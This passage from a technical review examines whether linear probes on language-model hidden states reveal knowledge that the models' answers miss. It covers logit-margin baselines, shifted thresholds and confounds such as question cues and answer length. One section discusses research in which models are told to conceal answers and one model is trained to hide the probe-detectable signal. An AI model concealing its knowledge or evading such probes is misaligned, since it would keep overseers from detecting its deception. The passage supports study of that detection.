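The accuracy gain comes from an unequal comparison, because the probe learned from examples with correct answers and the model received only the prompt. For TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues fitted the probe to 2,208 labelled examples, though many were the same question with its options in a different order. The splits contain 5,520 examples in total, but the dataset has at most 817 questions.

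A probe can learn from its training examples which kind of answer is often correct in a dataset. BBQ questions often don't give enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Park and colleagues report that a model chose this option 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. They suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model has encoded. But the probe may also have learned from its training examples that "undetermined" is often correct on BBQ, which is information the model didn't have.

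The probe's success still shows that the hidden state contains information about which questions can't be answered. To find out how much of the probe's gain comes from learning the task, researchers could give the model labelled examples in its prompt. They could also fit a small classifier to the model's option logits, using the probe's training examples. If this classifier were as accurate as the probe, the logits would already contain the missing information, and the gap would come from how the model turns them into a choice.

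Park and colleagues' KAPPA method, discussed later, changes the hidden state so that the model's choice follows the probe's prediction. This raises accuracy on several datasets, but the method uses the same trained probe, so it doesn't separate knowledge the model already had from what the probe learned about the task.

### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

The measures so far use one action per question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a score ranks many possible answers to the same question. Among all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, *K* is the share in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The stricter *K*\* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

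One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three of the scores they computed with Google's Gemma-2-9B: the probability that the model writes the answer; P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked; and the score from a linear probe.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
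|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of writing the answer puts three pairs in the right order, so its *K* is 3/8. P(True) gets five right, counting the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as a failure. The probe gets all eight right. Its scores are all below 0.5, so the usual cut-off would reject all six answers, but this doesn't affect *K*, which depends only on the order of the scores.

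*K* resembles AUC but compares only answers to the same question. When researchers pool answers to different questions, a score can reach a high AUC by separating easy questions from hard ones. This doesn't raise *K*, because adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change their order.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions of four kinds, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a record label or the writer of a work. For each question, they collected a greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers from the model, and added the reference answer if it was missing. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average *K* than any of the three scores based on the model's output.

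The average relative gap was 40%, with a gap of 57% for Gemma-2-9B and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. An increase in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, is a relative gap of 40%, although the difference is 20 percentage points. The comparison uses the best output score, which was always P(True), so the gap between the probe and what the models tend to write is even larger.

The probe had an advantage here too, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 labelled questions and gave P(True) no such training. They removed overlapping facts from the training set, so the probe couldn't have learned the test answers. It performed almost as well with half as many training questions, which suggests it used a feature the model already had. A better prompt might still improve P(True) and narrow the gap.

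The study's probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer, rather than at the end of the prompt. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 samples. The model may be able to recognise an answer it is given without having any trace of that answer in the state that produces its first token. These results therefore can't show that a first action failed to reflect knowledge available at the end of the prompt.

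A single labelling error can also change *K*\* from 1 to 0, whereas *K* changes less because it averages over all the pairs. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to label answers as correct or incorrect. After checking its labels by hand, they estimated that about 9% of the answers it accepted for the manufacturer questions were wrong.

### Choosing a measure

In this table, "threshold" means the point at which a score turns into a yes/no prediction or an action.

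| Measure | Question it answers | Sensitive to threshold? | Sensitive to class balance? | Sensitive to probe noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | How often does the action conflict with the label? | Yes | Yes | No, it uses no probe |
| MCC of label and action | Does the action follow the label better than chance? | Yes | Yes, but less than the mismatch rate | No, it uses no probe |
| Probe-to-action share | How often is the probe right when the action conflicts with the label? | Yes, for both the probe and the action | Yes | Yes |
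| Agreement | How often do the probe and the model choose the same option? | Yes, a bias towards one option changes it | Yes | Yes, noise usually lowers it |
| Accuracy gain | How much more often is the probe right than the model? | Yes, a bias in the model's choices can raise it | Yes, the probe can learn which answers are common | Yes, noise lowers it |
| KL divergence | How different are the two sets of probabilities? | It uses no cut-off, but a constant shift in the scores changes it | Yes | Yes, including errors in the probe's confidence |
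| *K* | Does a score rank correct answers above wrong ones for the same question? | No | No | Yes, noise lowers it |
| *K*\* | Does it rank every correct answer above every wrong one? | No | Yes, more answers make it harder to reach 1 | Yes, one misplaced answer is enough to change it |

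## Telling a shifted threshold from a lost signal

Suppose a model answers four yes/no questions. Its logit margins (YES minus NO) are 5 and 4 on the two questions where yes is correct, and 3 and 2 on the two where no is correct. All four margins are positive, so the model answers yes every time and scores 50%. But both "yes" questions have higher margins than both "no" questions, so the margin's AUC is 1. If the model answered yes only when the margin was above 3.5, it would get every question right.

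An accurate probe would disagree with this model on half the questions, and just as often with a model whose margins were unrelated to the correct answers. To tell the two models apart, researchers can compute the AUC of the margin against the same labels as the probe. This baseline needs only the logits of the two answer tokens, without any training or hidden states.

The threshold offset measures how far the margins are from the point where the model switches answers. It is the average of the margins divided by their standard deviation. In the example, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the offset is 3.1.

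### Comparing behaviour, margin and probe

Villuri and colleagues use the margin baseline to diagnose models whose answers are no better than chance. They distinguish three causes:

| Cause | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | High | High | A new threshold on the margin |
| Signal misses the readout direction | About 0.5 | High | A method that uses the hidden state |
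| No detectable signal | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Neither of these |

A model can have the first two problems at once. If the margin's AUC is 0.80 and the probe's is 0.95, a new threshold would help, but some of the signal would still be missing from the margin.

Each step from the final state to the margin to the answer can lose information about the correct answer but not add it. A linear probe on the final state could match the margin exactly by using the readout direction as its weights, so a score below the margin's suggests that the probe was poorly fitted.

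But the argument doesn't strictly apply to most probes, because they read a middle layer. Later attention blocks can bring in information from earlier tokens, so the margin may contain something that the middle-layer state at that position lacks. Even if both AUCs are low, a nonlinear probe might still find a signal.

### A model that always says yes

The main experiment uses the 600 valid conclusions described earlier and one false alternative for each, for a total of 1,200 trials. The prompt lists the premises and a candidate conclusion, then asks whether the conclusion follows, with YES or NO as the only permitted answers. Each of the 30 logical structures supplies 40 trials. Villuri and colleagues fitted the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

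Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The margin still had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, so most of the information needed to judge the conclusions had reached the output. It was lost there because every margin fell on the YES side of the threshold.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold on 29 structures at a time and applied it to the structure they had left out, which raised accuracy to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 logits, so the corrected model answers YES only when the probability of YES, relative to the other answer, is above about 95%.

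Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%, which is about as much as a threshold can do. If the margins for true and false conclusions are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of at most about 80%. The probe reached 89.8%, so the threshold accounts for 31.0 of the 39.8 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe, or 78%. Villuri and colleagues describe the remaining AUC difference of 0.076 as real but thin, though it amounts to almost nine points of accuracy.

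The 0.6B probe reads the state at the emitted YES, one position after the state that produced the margin. This difference probably matters little, because Villuri and colleagues tested probes at both positions and found AUCs of 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onwards. It matters more that part of the probe's success comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds without its premises, which the next section discusses.

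The threshold can also be set without labels. Half of the conclusions are true, so placing it at the median margin gives the same 81.0%. Another common method measures the model's bias on prompts with placeholders in place of the content. It reached only 55.9%, and its estimate of the offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

### Larger models

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
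|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Positive margins | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 4B and 8B models have almost no threshold problem, since about half of their margins are positive and half of the conclusions are true. But the 8B model does worse than the 4B model when it writes freely. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contain neither answer word, and Villuri and colleagues count these as wrong. Its accuracy on the other replies is 93.7%.

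Allowing the 8B model to answer only YES or NO raises its score from 84.8% to 94.3% with no fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues attribute their increase from 84.8% to 94.2% to calibration, but the improvement comes from reading the logits instead of the text, so it isn't evidence of a shifted threshold.

In the larger models, the margin still lacks a small amount of the signal that the probe picks up. The probe's AUC is higher than the margin's by 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, with confidence intervals that only just exclude zero. At 4B, the probe is right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 trials that the model gets wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95.0%, which means that it is also wrong on about 30 trials that the model gets right.

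### Changing the prompt

Accuracy depends on both the ranking and the offset. This table shows the accuracy that two margins would give at different offsets, assuming equal numbers of true and false items and normal distributions with the same spread:

| Threshold offset | Margin AUC 0.887 | Margin AUC 0.980 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 85% |
| 1 | 65% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% |
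| 4.6 | 50% | 50% |

At an offset of 2, the two models have almost the same accuracy, although one ranks the items far better. If changing the prompt shifts the offset, accuracy can fall sharply without any change in the ranking.

Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models: the three above, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. They combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. Three of the label pairs were meaningful words such as YES and NO, and these three pairs gave 90 combinations of model and prompt. Across those 90 combinations, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the size of the offset was −0.93. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as the offset grows.

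The arithmetic in the table guarantees some of this correlation, and some reflects differences between the five models. The stronger evidence comes from within each model, where the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold to each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 points.

A threshold fitted to one phrasing works less well on another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Researchers therefore need to refit the threshold whenever they change the prompt.

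Worked examples in the prompt also shift the margins. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B four examples from two structures and tested it on the 1,120 trials from the other 28 structures. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%, close to the result of fitting a threshold. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly shifted the margins, but they also reordered some trials. The Spearman correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79, but a uniform shift would have given 1.

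Letting the same model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margin could achieve. The extra tokens presumably let the model compute something that wasn't in the margin at the end of the prompt.

Training on human preferences doesn't seem to cause the offset. Before the models were trained to follow instructions, the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6, while the 4B model's was −0.2.

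### Weak signals and reversed rankings

The maze task described earlier, in which the model checks an ant's final position, gives a different result. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time, but on paths of four to six steps the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was very little signal for either method to find. Giving the same answer to everything is therefore not enough to show that a model has hidden knowledge.

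On paths of two or three steps, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. The state contains a moderate signal, but most of it lies outside the readout direction. Even the best threshold on the margin would give an accuracy of only about 56%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the maze task, the margin's AUC was 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

Arbitrary labels cause a problem that the three-way diagnosis doesn't cover. When Villuri and colleagues told the models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the larger models' margins sometimes reversed. With the options in one order, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

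Fitting a threshold left accuracy near 50%, because no threshold can correct a reversed margin. The margin still contains the information, since reversing its sign would give an AUC of 0.97. An AUC far below 0.5 indicates a third case in which the margin contains the answer but the model doesn't give it. As with a probe, researchers should choose the sign on separate data.

### When the logits lack the signal

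The clearest evidence for signal loss before the logits comes from models that take speech as input. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) gave five such models recordings from two collections, CREMA-D and VESUS, and asked whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The models replied with an option letter.

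Peng and Nuchged adapted the margin baseline to four options by fitting a linear classifier to the three independent differences between the four logits. If the model's only problem is how it turns the logits into a choice, this classifier should do as well as a probe on the full hidden state. They tested both on speakers whose recordings they hadn't used for fitting.

| Model and recordings | Model's answer | Classifier on option logits | Probe on hidden state |
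|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of all ten cases | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |

For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, most of the missing accuracy is recoverable from the logits, but for Phi-4-MM very little is. On average, a better rule for using the logits closes 9.7 points (35%) of the 27.8-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. Closing the other 65% requires the hidden state. This split is nearly the reverse of the one for Qwen3-0.6B on logic.

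The classifier can rescale and combine the logits as well as shift them. Peng and Nuchged also tested shifts alone. They averaged the probability the model gave each option across the unlabelled recordings, then subtracted the logarithm of that average from the option's logit. An option with an average probability of 0.40 loses 1.39 logits relative to one with 0.10. These shifts raised accuracy in all ten cases, by 6.2 points on average. The method assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were in these recordings.

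The probe has an advantage over the classifier because it uses thousands of numbers instead of three. A small neural network on the same three differences did only slightly better than the linear classifier, reaching 37.6% for Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, so the classifier's linearity isn't the main limitation. Peng and Nuchged still treat the gap as a difference in performance rather than an exact measure of lost information.

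They suggest that these models keep details of the speaker's voice that training never required them to express in words. In a further test that supports this, they took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions and, outside the readout directions, swapped the part of the hidden state that best predicted emotion. This changed the answer at most 2.1 points more often than swapping random directions did, while swapping the readout component had an effect of up to 36.3 points. The extra information therefore had little influence on the answer, although a probe could read it.

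### Evidence from yes/no errors

Ding and Zhang also report a large loss between the hidden state and the answer. On their 80 questions about cause and effect, a probe was almost always right, but the models' yes/no answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. They don't report an AUC for the final margin, so we can't tell how much of the loss occurs before the logits.

The answers give a partial check. If the ranking is perfect and only the threshold has shifted, the model's errors will be all wrong yeses or all wrong noes. If it makes both kinds of error, some pairs must be in the wrong order, because every question answered yes has a higher margin than every question answered no.

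Qwen2.5-7B said yes to 56 of the 80 questions, but yes was the correct answer to only 38 of the 80. It wrongly said yes to 29 questions and wrongly said no to 11. Pairing each question whose correct answer is yes with each whose correct answer is no gives 38 × 42 = 1,596 pairs. These errors put 29 × 11 = 319 of them in the wrong order, so the margin's AUC can't be above 0.80. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.61. A threshold shift can't explain these models' errors on its own.

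Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, said yes to every question. Their answers are consistent with any ranking, so they might have the problem that Villuri and colleagues found.

Ding and Zhang also tried Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the margin, on Qwen2.5-7B with different wording. The margin separated the calibration examples perfectly at about −6 logits, and they dismissed the result as an artefact. But if those examples included both kinds of question, the result is what we would expect from a shifted threshold.

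They then tested four answer formats, including True/False and yes/no in Chinese. Accuracy was 19% to 38%, but the correct answer was always the first option. A preference for the second option could therefore produce these scores however well the model ranked the items, and AUC cannot be computed to check the ranking because all the items belong to one class.

The probe's result is uncertain too. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label was partly confounded with the format of the question, and they rely on a more controlled set of questions to support their claim about the hidden state. On that set, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both correct every time. The controlled questions therefore support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between the probe and the answers.

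### Choosing from the whole vocabulary

A factual question such as where someone was born has no fixed pair of answer tokens. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 such questions. They defined the margin as the logit of the correct answer's first token minus the highest logit among other tokens that contain a letter or digit. A negative margin counts as a failure.

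They then looked for signs of the correct token in the middle layers. A failure counted as readable if the correct token scored higher there than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces. A trained probe found 27% to 31% of failures readable, compared with 10% to 15% for the same probe trained on random labels.

The test at the output is harder than the one in the middle layers, so these results don't show that the information was lost before the output. The correct token has to outscore at most eight other answers in the middle layers, but every other token in the vocabulary at the output. It could rank second in the final logits and still count as a failure. A matched margin baseline would check whether the final logits also rank it above those same answers.

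Ruscio and Thompson looked for something like a shifted threshold. They averaged the final states over all the questions and found that this average state favoured the wrong token over the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures. Common tokens tended to score higher in the average state, which puts rarer correct answers at a disadvantage. But removing the direction associated with token frequency corrected the first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. Removing that direction is a narrower correction than subtracting each token's average logit, which would remove all the fixed preferences.

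Raising the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers was much more effective. It corrected 83% to 92% of failures, although only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were then right. This edit requires knowing the correct answer and raises a different token on each question. Its success shows that the correct token needed more support, which would be true whether the information was lost or merely weak.

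The margin itself is easy to compute incorrectly, as happened in an earlier version of the study. The software returned a final state that was already normalised, and Ruscio and Thompson normalised it again, which applied the learned scaling constants twice. The top token in the resulting logits matched the model's own top token as little as 16% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. After correcting the error, they withdrew a conclusion about differences between model families. Anyone computing margins from saved states should first check that those states reproduce the model's own logits.

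### How far the threshold result extends

Villuri and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic English tasks, split equally between yes and no answers. They didn't study tool calls. The margin baseline can be applied to tool calls unchanged, but the counts reported by Cheng and colleagues suggest that moving the threshold would help less there than it did on logic.

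With 1,526 needless calls and 140 missed ones, the margin's AUC for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic can be at most 0.89, by the same counting of pairs. If the margins were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC would be about 0.72. A higher threshold should remove many needless calls but would also cause more missed calls.

For Llama-3.2-3B, which called the calculator less often when it needed the tool than when it didn't, the maximum is 0.77 and the corresponding estimate is 0.45. A new threshold would probably help very little. Cheng and colleagues recorded P(call), which ranks questions in the same order as the margin, so computing the actual AUC would require no further model runs.

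Setting a threshold for tool calls is also harder. Qwen3-8B needs the calculator for only 14.4% of the arithmetic questions, so a threshold at the median would make it call the tool more than three times as often as necessary. Researchers need labelled examples or a good estimate of how often the tool is needed. The highest-scoring alternative to the tool token also changes between prompts, so a single offset may combine several preferences.

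One threshold is not enough for an open vocabulary, because two answers have one relative offset, four have three, and Qwen3's whole vocabulary has more than 150,000. These offsets would be difficult to estimate from ordinary questions because most tokens are rarely the correct answer. The margin baseline is still useful if researchers choose a set of plausible answers for each question and test whether the final logits and the probe each rank the correct answer above the others in that set.

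## What a probe may be reading instead of knowledge

If a probe ranks held-out questions well, something in the hidden state correlates with the label. That may be the model's knowledge, but it may also be the length of the question, the year it mentions or the word the model is about to write. The margin baseline can't distinguish these explanations because the logits can depend on the same cues, so each alternative to knowledge needs its own control.

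### Cues in the question

The state at the end of the prompt contains a lot of information about the prompt, so a probe can predict success from any feature of the question that correlates with difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes how this happens with dates. Researchers often combine easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model gets many of the early questions right and most of the late ones wrong, so a probe for correct answers can do well by detecting a year such as 2025.

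Kazei's own set of 784 questions includes 153 obscure ones about early events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B answered 33% of these correctly, compared with 62% of the well-known early questions and 19% of the late ones, so an early date no longer implies a correct answer. The three categories still partly predict correctness, since ranking the questions by category alone gives an AUC of 0.68.

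Kazei therefore compares the probe with four classifiers that never see the hidden state. One uses the words of the question, and another uses numerical features of its text. A third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds the category as well. The relevant result is the probe's accuracy minus that of the best of these classifiers on the same data splits.

| What the probe predicts for Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Gain over best text classifier |
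|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 784 | +2.4 points |
| Correct or not, early events only | 296 | +3.0 points |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 153 | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | +7.4 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer, late events only | 393 | +9.6 points |

The three differences for correctness are no larger than the variation between data splits, which was 3.1 to 6.3 points. The probe also had an advantage, because Kazei took the probe's best result from 29 layers but chose among only four text classifiers. The gains for refusal are about four times the variation between splits, but refusing is an action. For this model, the hidden state therefore clearly added information about what the model would do, but little or none about whether its answer would be correct.

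Other models gave different results. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, the probe for correctness beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Text classifiers may explain the performance of one model's probe but little of another's, so researchers have to run them for each model.

The arithmetic labels used by Cheng and colleagues are especially open to this explanation, because the questions come from only 13 templates. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on 578 of the 4,000 questions, and 280 of the 4,000 are products of two three-digit numbers, like 867 × 671. A rule that predicts "needed" for these products and "not needed" for everything else would have an MCC of 0.67 if Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for all 280, and 0.41 if it needed it for two-thirds of them. The probes for tool need exceeded 0.4 across many layers for most models,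 so recognising the template could in principle account for much of their success.

The strict label makes this more plausible, because a model that gets a type of product right 90% of the time would still be labeled as needing the calculator for about 65% of such products. Length could have the same effect, since expressions have up to 39 terms.

Researchers can fit a text classifier separately to each model's labels, just as they do with a probe, so the classifier can work even if the labels are specific to each model. The probes were weaker on TruthfulQA, which has no arithmetic templates. We would expect this if templates helped the probes on arithmetic, but factual knowledge may also be harder to decode.

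A good control would give a classifier the template, the length of the expression and the number of digits, and test it on the same questions as the probe. Researchers could also compute the probe's AUC within each template, where the template can't help. Another test is to train a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict Qwen3-8B's failures. If it does as well as a probe on Qwen3-8B's own states, both are probably reading how hard the question looks, rather than anything specific to Qwen3-8B.

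### Probes that learn the labels themselves

A powerful probe can also do well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Its probes were fitted to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, an early language model, produces for that word in a sentence.

In the real task, the probe should label "dog" and "cat" as nouns. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "cat" as an adverb. A probe can predict these labels in a new sentence only by identifying each word and using the label it memorized for that word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

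| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better on the random labels. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and units during training, didn't reliably help.

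Control tasks rely on the same words appearing in both training and testing, but questions at the end of the prompt usually occur only once. If researchers gave every question its own random label, no probe, however powerful, could predict the labels of new questions. For the arithmetic set, they could instead assign one random label to each template. A high score would then show that the states encode the template, which would make the test within templates essential.

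Testing a probe on new questions is enough to reveal simple memorisation. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, fitted four probes of increasing size to a model's states before it had written any reasoning, to predict its final answer to a puzzle. The largest had 6.3 million parameters. As probe size increased, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 16% and 19%, close to the roughly 18% expected from guessing.

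Selectivity only tests whether a probe could have learned arbitrary labels, so a highly selective probe may still be reading cues in the question. For example, a probe that detects the year in Kazei's questions would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and would therefore have high selectivity.

Researchers also disagree about what the control score measures. The method assumes that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by applying the same probes to a model with random parameters. Accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially, so the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task may be much simpler than the task it is supposed to match, because it gives each word one fixed label, while many words change their part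 of speech with context.

### Conclusions that sound plausible

Probes can also detect how plausible an answer sounds. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a false conclusion may sound odd even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises, so a probe could detect that oddness whether or not the model has checked the logic.

Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt and, separately, by replacing them with premises from another problem. The probe's AUC was 0.962 with the right premises, 0.817 with none and 0.828 with the wrong ones. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion, but the right premises added to the signal.

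The results differ widely between types of false conclusion, which the average doesn't show. Some false conclusions swap two roles, for example by changing "the auditor informed the manager" to "the manager informed the auditor". Both versions use the same words and sound equally natural. For these role swaps, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. The study has only 46 role swaps, but this difference is too large to be chance. For negated conclusions, the AUC was 0.933 even without the premises.

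The overall result therefore depends heavily on the mix of items. About 78% of the 1,103 false conclusions reverse or negate a statement, and a probe can detect that kind of change from plausibility alone. A benchmark made mostly of role swaps would be a much better test of whether the model has used the premises.

Simple text classifiers would have missed much of this. A measure of word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model reached 0.642, both below the 0.817 that a probe on the model's own states reached without the premises. Where the task allows it, removing the information the model supposedly used is therefore a stricter control than adding a few text features.

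In the maze task, the false positions look no different from the true ones and the AUC without the path was 0.500, so the probe's AUC of 0.704 on short paths must come from the moves. The logit margin needs the same control on the logic task, because a model might lean towards YES when a conclusion sounds plausible. Part of the margin's AUC of 0.887 may therefore not depend on the premises.

### Written answers and how researchers grade them

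The task above restricts the model to YES or NO, so all answers have the same form. Many studies instead let the model write freely and use a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues found that simple features of the written answer could explain these probes' success.

Models wrote the conclusions themselves, and two large language models graded the results. Probes on the hidden states were then compared with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Combining the two did no better than the visible features alone, because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot.

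The grading method also affected the results. When Villuri and colleagues tried labels based on how many keywords an answer shared with the correct one, the visible features and the probe performed almost equally, with AUCs of 0.870 and 0.856. But keyword overlap depends partly on how much the model writes, so any probe that detects answer length can predict these labels, even when the answer is wrong. The probe also succeeded on new data, which would normally count as evidence of a real signal. It did so because the link between length and keyword overlap held there too. After proper grading, the share of strictly correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

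A probe at the end of the prompt reads the model's state before the reply is written, but reply length can still confound it. Dong and colleagues found that the state at that point predicts how long the reply will be. If longer replies contain more keywords, a probe can predict the keyword label from the expected length alone.

Villuri and colleagues also tested probes on the state before the answer, the closest match to the prompt end. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, the depth of the argument and the length of the prompt, beat every probe in transfer tests. Di Cicco's probe for programming tasks did much better than prompt length, so the outcome depends on the task. Villuri and colleagues argue that this design can't show that the states contain knowledge when models write freely, but they don't conclude that the states contain none.

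### Planned answers with the sign reversed

If a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions at random and a researcher keeps only the roughly 500 it got wrong, the correct answer to every remaining question is the opposite of the model's answer. A probe could then be right every time by detecting which answer the model is about to give and predicting the opposite. This would seem to show that the model knew the truth but said something else.

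The same problem arises when researchers tell a model to lie. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) fitted a probe to a task with two possible answers, using only trials where the model concealed what it knew, and the probe scored 0.985. Dingeto then ran a belief-versus-output test, fitting the probe on trials where the model answered honestly and testing it on trials where the model concealed the answer, and the score fell to chance. The planned answer on honest trials is also the correct one, so fitting on them does not train the probe to reverse the planned answer.

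A probe that detected the planned answer the same way on both kinds of trial would do worse than chance, because it would give the model's false answer each time. A fall to chance suggests instead that the probe's direction stopped working when the instructions changed. In either case, the 0.985 was not evidence that the state contained the correct answer separately from the planned one.

The reversal is also less useful with more than two options. If the model plans to choose a wrong answer from four options, ruling that answer out leaves three, so a probe that reads only the planned answer can be right about a third of the time.

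Dingeto's preferred method does much better than that. It reads the hidden state at the last token of each option and computes the average difference between the states of correct and incorrect options. For a new question, it picks the option whose state lies furthest in the direction of that difference. Across eight models told to hide their answers, it found the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models didn't know. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the signal was strongest at layer 24 of 43 and almost disappeared close to the output, where a copy of the planned answer would normally be strongest.

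The method reads option tokens inside the prompt, so it can't show that the same information is available at the end of the prompt, and neither can the rankings by Gekhman and colleagues. A low score is also hard to interpret. When Dingeto trained one model to hide the signal while keeping its ability to answer, the score fell to the level of questions the model didn't know.

For tool calls, the earlier counts limit how well a probe could score by detecting only the planned action. On arithmetic, the MCC between Qwen3-8B's calls and its need for the calculator is 0.22, so a probe that detected only the coming call, even perfectly, would score 0.22. For Llama-3.2-3B, the MCC is −0.07, and such a probe could score 0.07 by reversing its predictions. Most of the probes Cheng and colleagues fitted scored above 0.4 on arithmetic, so they must use something besides the call. The margin may contain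 more information than the call, so it still needs a separate comparison.

### The next word

Some probes predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, but this doesn't necessarily show that the model has already decided. A model that is about to write a candidate's name must have information about that name in its hidden state. If the name is also the final answer, the probe may be detecting preparation for the next word rather than a decision.

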